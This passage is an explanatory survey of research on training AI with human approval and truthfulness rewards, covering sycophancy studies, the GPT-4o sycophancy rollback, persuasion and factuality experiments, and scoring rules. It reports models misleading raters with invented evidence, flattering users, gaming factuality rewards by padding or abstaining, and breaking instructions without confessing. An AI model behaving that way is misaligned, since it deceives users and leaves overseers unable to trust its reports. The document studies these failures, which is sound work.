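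Bakker helped write the proposal for reinforcement learning from community feedback, and X now has a feature that resembles the Habermas Machine's cycle of drafts and criticism. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" on X. Contributors rate the drafts and suggest changes, and Grok then revises them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context. Notes generally became more helpful over several revisions, and suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim made the most difference.

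This is encouraging because the most effective criticism concerned the notes' content rather than their style. X's process also rejects drafts that a language model rates as likely to be inaccurate, and this check does not depend on popularity. Yet collaborative notes reached Helpful status less often than notes by people or AI programs alone, largely because too few people took part. More discussion may produce a better note, but it uses attention that the Community Writer was designed to save.

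### Scoring chatbots for even-handedness

A chatbot's answer to a political question usually reaches one person, so people from different political camps don't vote on it. AI developers have instead used other AI models to judge whether a chatbot treats both sides alike.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair consists of requests for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an essay in favor of a policy and an essay against it. A grading model compares the two answers and judges whether they are equally helpful and engaged. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the chatbot refused.

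Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher, at 97% and 96%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Those models are now old, but the results show that models with similar scores on one of the three measures can differ on another. Opus and Sonnet were almost equally even-handed, but Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet in only 28%.

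OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance, a form of sycophancy
- expressing political opinions as the chatbot's own
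- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of it. The second figure is low partly because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics.

A model could do well on either test by saying less. Suppose one chatbot writes two detailed essays, with eight pieces of evidence for a policy and six against, while another writes two vague sentences for each side. Anthropic's comparison could penalize the first chatbot for the difference and rate the second as perfectly even, though a reader would learn more from the first. Most of the faults on OpenAI's list are things an answer contains, so a shorter answer leaves less room for them. Both tests record refusals, which would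 expose a model that simply declined to answer, but a model can be evasive without refusing.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) turns this kind of test into a training reward and also rewards helpfulness, to discourage balanced but useless answers. On half of its 1,000 training prompts, which concern helpfulness, the least helpful answers lose 4 points and the most helpful gain 2. On the other half, a judge gives 4 points for a balanced tone, 2 for a slight tilt and 1 for a strong one, with up to 3 more for helpfulness. Even if training simply adds the two scores, a helpful answer with a slight tilt gets 5 points, more than the 4 for a balanced but useless one, and an answer that is both balanced and helpful gets 7.

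This makes empty balance a poor strategy, but none of the rewards measures whether an answer is true. Equal treatment is a sensible aim for the many political questions that have no agreed answer, but whether Spencer Pratt received any of 24,000 votes has a factual answer. A chatbot that made an equally strong case for each answer would be even-handed, but half of what it wrote would support a false answer.

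## Training AI on approval: when trust rises and reliability falls

Most training on human feedback uses the approval of individual raters or users, not agreement between political camps. An individual is easier to please because nobody with opposing views has to approve the same answer. Training on individual approval can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and to wrong answers that flatter nobody but are hard to recognize as wrong.

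### Mistakes that raters cannot see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge these arguments. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and earned twice as much if they were right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, during which they could run their own tests.

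The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
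|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, and they often passed every test the students wrote.

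Wen and colleagues' figures are not a good estimate of how much a typical developer's RLHF training misleads people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' raters did accept more wrong answers, but the faulty training may have been the cause.

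Simple arithmetic shows where the incentive comes from. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that raters approve, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

$$A = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 68%. The model could raise it to 78% by getting about 93% of its answers right, or by making the same mistakes but arguing for them well enough that raters approve 75% of its wrong answers.

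Better arguments for wrong answers also weaken the incentive to be right. At first, a right answer is 30 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one ($a - b$). Once raters approve 75% of wrong answers, the difference is only 5 points, so further training on approval provides much less incentive to correct mistakes.

The easiest way for a model to win approval depends on what raters can see. They can quickly tell whether an answer is fluent, confident and in line with their own views, but checking whether it is true takes time and often expertise. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic.

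*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed people's choices between answers in data from the AI company Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing a model for these predicted preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

Some ratings may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form an opinion on the spot, using whatever cues the question provides. In two datasets used for RLHF, they found that raters' inconsistencies were systematic, so averaging more ratings would not remove them. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority judgment of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This problem mainly affects judgments about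 values, whereas a rater who wrongly accepts a faulty program may do so consistently.

### The GPT-4o update and the appeal of agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. Besides flattering users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the previous version three days later.

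OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

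OpenAI also relied on approval when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The company's automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favorable user data. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured much the same thing the new reward had encouraged.

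OpenAI's sycophantic model is the best-known real case of approval training going wrong, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the thumbs-up reward contributed or how far the model's accuracy fell. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over it even if users liked the model.

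Experiments suggest that the trial's favorable result was not due to chance. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where sycophancy means taking the user's side too readily. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum's users had decided the poster was in the wrong, but the models supported the poster 51% of the time on average.

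The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the last one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The table shows how ratings from people with the sycophantic chatbot differed from the other group's, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot |
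|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who thought an adviser was objective were also more strongly influenced by its support, so misplaced trust made the bad advice more influential.

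Nobody knew who was at fault in these personal conflicts, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have deserved it. The other two experiments avoid this problem by having participants imagine situations from the Reddit forum in which voters had judged the person to be wrong. Participants trusted the supportive chatbot more in those experiments too. But none of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as support, so the difference in trust could come partly from people resenting criticism. Either way, a developer who picks the version that users rate higher would pick the supportive one.

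In one of the experiments, people's belief that they were right depended on whether the advice took their side. Making the advice warm and humanlike had no significant effect on that belief, and neither did telling people that a person had written it.

### How training for warmth affects accuracy

Cheng and colleagues changed the tone while controlling which side the advice took. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to adopt a warm tone also changes what it says. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, signaling that it is trustworthy, friendly and sociable. Training for warmth is therefore close to training for trust, although no users rated the answers during training.

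The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style, keeping the facts and meaning the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

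The difference also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests. The smaller increases still matter because the extra errors were most common when users were sad or mistaken and most needed a reliable answer. The models' scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

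Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style, not fine-tuning itself, caused the warm models' extra errors. Instructing models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, also tended to increase errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

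*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that the original experiment also needs a comparison with models trained on the same conversations without any particular tone. The objection is fair, because if the conversations themselves made the models less accurate and the cold style happened to compensate, it would be wrong to attribute the whole decline to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways.

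Other ways of making models warmer may harm reliability less. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a form of training that made models both warmer and safer, though their accuracy on a general-knowledge test still fell modestly.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the trade-off between warmth and accuracy from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship. Raters may reinforce it by rewarding warmth over correctness. If either explanation is right, models might benefit from training that rewards warmth and accuracy together, or that includes examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

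### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

A company that uses AI to write advertisements wants people to buy its product, and a campaign wants people to vote for its candidate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for such audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages each time, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. A second training method also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

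GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. These are the results for the second version:

| Message | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitch | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statement | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
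| Campaign statement | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media post | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media post | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The audience saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could make a pitch more attractive with no risk of being checked.

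El and Zou's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media was Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. They also report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. After training, Llama's social media posts won more often and were more accurate, so success with an audience does not always require more falsehoods.

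El and Zou tested only one of these results on people. Given pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The model's writing therefore appealed to real people as well as simulated buyers, at least for sales.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence on persuasion. In total, 76,977 British adults talked with AI models that were trying to change their minds on political issues. The researchers measured people's opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversations, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. An AI model did most of the checking, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

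The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With two open Llama models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

Other ways of making models more persuasive reduced their accuracy more. Telling models to persuade people with facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed this instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not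 said what changed in its training between the two.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims in the most persuasive conversations, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in an average one, so a listener would hear about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

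Models seem to persuade people by making many claims, and they seem to become less accurate as they make more. The false claims themselves do not seem to add to the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. If so, developers could penalize false claims without making their models much less persuasive, though the researchers did not test this.

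When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, while persuasion hardly changed. Accuracy fell when the system searched for the most persuasive reply, which put more optimization pressure on the score.

### Approval as useful evidence

People's approval still contains information about quality, and training on it helped turn programs that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. Even after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI called the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training on predicted preferences raised the gold reward at first and lowered it only later.

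The approval formula suggests that such training should work when raters can usually tell right answers from wrong ones. If they approve 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones, a model can gain a lot by becoming more accurate and little by arguing for its mistakes, until it finds a way to hide them. As with eBay ratings, approval is more reliable when people find out whether it was deserved, so the training should work better for a recipe that a user has tried than for medical advice, political claims or a quarrel described by one side.

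Developers can also combine approval with other rewards, as OpenAI did before the balance shifted in April 2025. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained a model directly on correctness. It gave more correct answers, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Recent models do very well on simple tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran three such tests on four models, including one that checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Under two ways of prompting, 22 of the 24 sycophancy rates were 0%, and the highest was 6.7%. The samples were tiny, but chatbots today are probably less likely than those in 2025 to agree with a user who believes the Earth is flat.

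The same paper found much more sycophancy in a test of personal advice. Given ten posts from the Reddit forum, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the poster's misleading framing half the time under ordinary prompting. Ten posts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the contrast with the simple tests is consistent with larger studies.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations. In 390 scenarios, a good answer had to avoid sycophancy, and in another 110 it had to give the user deserved support. Without special instructions, the models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios, and five of the eight failed about half or more. Of the failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, so single-question tests would miss most of them.

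The researchers then instructed the models to prioritize accuracy. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but they also withheld deserved support more often. Two of the models show the range of the effect:

| | Sycophantic: ordinary prompt | Sycophantic: accuracy prompt | Too cold: ordinary prompt | Too cold: accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
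| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

If one sentence of instructions can remove most of the sycophancy, the models can already answer well. Their default behavior reflects choices developers made during training, deliberately or not.

There is little sign that the industry is steadily reducing sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave users more reasons for what they wanted to do than against it, and newer models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than older ones. This is a rough measure, because some plans deserve more support than criticism, and it covers only first replies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores for Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which was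 no better than 2.0.

Developers who reduce sycophancy risk losing users to a more agreeable competitor, if people value agreement as much as Cheng and colleagues' participants did. However, they may be able to reduce it without making their models unpleasant. In the *FIGS* tests without special instructions, Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate, 26.2%, but was too cold in 26.4% of the scenarios that called for support. GPT-6 Astra was almost as resistant to sycophancy and was too cold in only 0.9% of those scenarios.

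## Rewarding AI for truthfulness directly

Developers who can check answers can reward a model for being right rather than for winning approval. Wen and colleagues did this with their comparison model. But truthfulness also requires confidence that matches the evidence, and rewarding only right answers can discourage that.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a model answers a question and states a probability $p$ that its answer is right. Someone then checks the answer and records 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared difference between $p$ and that result, so lower is better. If the model's real probability of being right is $q$, its expected loss is

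$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The model can't change the last term by stating a different number, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$, so its expected loss is lowest when it states its real probability. With $q = 0.7$, the expected loss is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A scoring formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some formulas that look just as reasonable reward exaggeration. If the loss were the absolute difference between $p$ and the result, without squaring, a model that believed a claim was 70% likely to be true would have an expected loss of 0.42 if it reported 70% and only 0.30 if it reported 100%.

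Confidence trained with a proper scoring rule is only as reliable as the grader that checks the answers. If a grader accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, a model that is 40% sure of an answer scores best on average by stating 70%, because that is how often the grader will accept such answers. If the Brier score were applied to human approval, it would teach a model to predict whether people will approve of its answer.

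### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and do not ask for probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that under this rule guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance, and sometimes scores better. They found right-or-wrong grading in nine of ten popular tests. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

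They trace such errors, known as hallucinations, to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say it doesn't know, but developers choose methods and models by their test scores, and abstaining lowers those scores.

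A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with a probability $c$ of being right expects $c - (1-c)L$ points from answering, which is more than zero only if $c > L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a confidence of $t$, the tester sets $L/(1+L) = t$, which gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer must cost 3 points:

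| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Some school examinations have long used such penalties. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large. The published version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested whether stated penalties would make it worthwhile for developers to reduce errors. The researchers gave four models from 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict.

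| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers from every model, but a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject it in all four cases. When the scoring included a stated penalty, the safeguard raised every score.

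Telling the models about the penalty also helped by itself. Grok 4 scored 0.22 when testers told it about a penalty of 1, but would have scored 0.02 if they had applied the penalty without mentioning it. The models still answered far too often when they were unsure. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty reveals overconfidence, but developers still have to train models to correct it. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well only when it knows the penalty would still mislead them.

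The opposite mistake is to make abstaining too attractive. The reward for the legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* depended on surface features of its answers and did not penalize abstaining. The paper proves that never committing to an answer is optimal under such a reward. After training, the share of the model's outputs in the required answer format had fallen by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole drop in its accuracy. The model may still have been able to answer the questions, since its accuracy rose on the few it did answer.

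### Training for calibration

Developers can also put a proper scoring rule into the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $p$, and rewarded it with

$$R = a - (p - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One might worry that the model would choose answers it knows to be wrong and report zero confidence, since that makes the Brier loss zero. But the formula for the expected loss shows that an answer with a chance $q$ of being right, honestly reported, earns $q - q(1-q) = q^2$ on average. This is never negative, and it rises with $q$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating how probable it is.

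Not every proper scoring rule works here, and the logarithmic score is one that fails. For an answer given with confidence $p$, its penalty is $-\ln p$ if the answer is right and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is wrong, so the penalty has no upper limit. If this score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer at 50% confidence would receive an average reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

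Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

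| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the six other datasets, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, while the combined reward roughly halved calibration error. This is good evidence that rewarding calibration need not reduce accuracy, and that some of the benefit carries over to unfamiliar questions.

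However, a model's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and assigns 62.1% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to believe. Its Brier score would be about 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, which is only a little better, so it had mostly learned how often it was right overall.

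### How models game factuality scores

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, with no single correct answer to compare it with. Automatic checkers therefore split an answer into claims, search the web for evidence on each, and use a language model to check whether the evidence supports it. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision.

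Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) turned one of these checkers into a training reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They had noticed that models trained to reason about mathematics and programming often did worse on facts. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training.

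Precision is easy to game because an answer with one safe fact can score as well as an answer with 50 correct ones. In one early test, fine-tuning on the most precise answers cut the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Rewarding detail as well can lead a model to add correct facts that don't answer the question. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

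To counter both tricks, the researchers used the reward

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W.$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number of claims. $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters under several combinations of weights, and had GPT-4o compare the results with the original model's answers:

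| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

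The version trained for precision and detail had the highest precision but won the fewest comparisons with the original. Chen and colleagues found that it padded its answers with general truths that had little to do with the question. The relevance term corrected most of this problem, and they gave detail no weight when training their main model.

In this experiment, the number of supported claims rose even when precision was the only reward, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1 per answer. The 1 in the denominator may partly explain the rise. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that a single correct claim gives a reward of 0.5, while ten correct claims give 0.91.

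These gains depend on the quality of the automatic checks. No human verified the answers, and the final evaluation used different models from the training but the same method of extracting and checking claims. A false claim that appears on many websites could therefore pass the checks in both training and evaluation. The relevance term also brings back a form of approval, since it rewards whatever the judge model prefers.

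*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a reward that combines the correctness of the final answer with the average factual support across the sentences of the model's reasoning. This makes it harder for the model to earn full marks by reaching the right answer through invented facts. The method needs reliable evidence for every step, and so far it covers only questions for which such evidence exists.

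### Scoring answers without an answer key

For many questions, nobody can check the answer soon enough or cheaply enough to use it in a reward. For such cases, economists have designed scoring methods that compare people's reports with one another.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method that uses each person's report to forecast another person's report and rewards the first person by applying a proper scoring rule to the forecast. Suppose that half of the articles on a site are reliable, and that a careful reader judges a reliable article sound 80% of the time and an unreliable one sound 20% of the time. If one reader finds an article sound, the chance that a second reader will agree is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. If the first reader finds it doubtful, the chance that the second will find it sound is 32%. The site turns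 the first reader's report into one of these two forecasts and scores that forecast against the second reader's report, using the Brier score.

| First reader | Second reader | First reader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Reports honestly | 0.22 |
| Reports the opposite of what she thinks | Reports honestly | 0.35 |
| Always says "sound" | Always says "sound" | 0.10 |

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by departing from it alone. But the last row, where both readers agree to call everything sound, is also an equilibrium, and they lose less than two honest readers would, without having to read anything. The site also needs to know the percentages in advance to calculate the forecasts.

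Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes that second requirement. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. People earn points when their answer is more common than predicted. If $x$ is the share of people who gave an answer and $y$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, everyone who gave it earns $\ln(x/y)$. People also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict honestly.

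Suppose 100 people name the capital of Australia. Sixty say Sydney and expect 85% of people to agree. Forty correctly say Canberra, but they know that the mistake is common and expect 70% to say Sydney. The mean prediction for Sydney is about 79%, so Sydney scores $\ln(0.60/0.79) \approx -0.27$. The mean prediction for Canberra is about 20%, so Canberra scores $\ln(0.40/0.20) \approx +0.70$. The informed minority's answer scores higher, although a vote would have chosen Sydney.

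Prelec proved that in a large enough group with the same background assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium earns people a higher score for their answers. If everybody gives the same answer and predicts that everybody will, their answers score $\ln(1/1) = 0$, so the lazy agreement that defeats peer prediction earns no reward.

Coordinated groups can still manipulate the result. If 20 of the people who say Sydney agree to predict that only 1% of the others will say it, the mean prediction for Sydney drops to 32%. Sydney then scores +0.62 and Canberra +0.33. Each of the 20 loses about two points for an inaccurate prediction, but someone who runs 20 accounts to promote an answer would accept that loss.

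Both methods reward people for saying what they believe, which may be false. Suppose that 20% of people believe a conspiracy theory and everyone underestimates how many do. The truth serum then gives that belief a high score because it is more common than predicted. AI judges would make this worse if they had learned the same errors from similar training data, because their agreement would look like independent evidence. Checking a random sample of reports against the facts would help, but only where somebody can establish the facts.

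### Confessions

When a model takes a shortcut, its own report may be the only available evidence of it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* presented a way to reward a model for reporting its shortcuts. The model first answers as usual, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, style and safety. A further message then asks for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Because this score never affects the reward for the answer, a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

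OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI counts all cases in this figure, including those without misbehavior, so the proportion of misbehavior that went unreported must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, it would have failed to report about 9% of its misbehavior.

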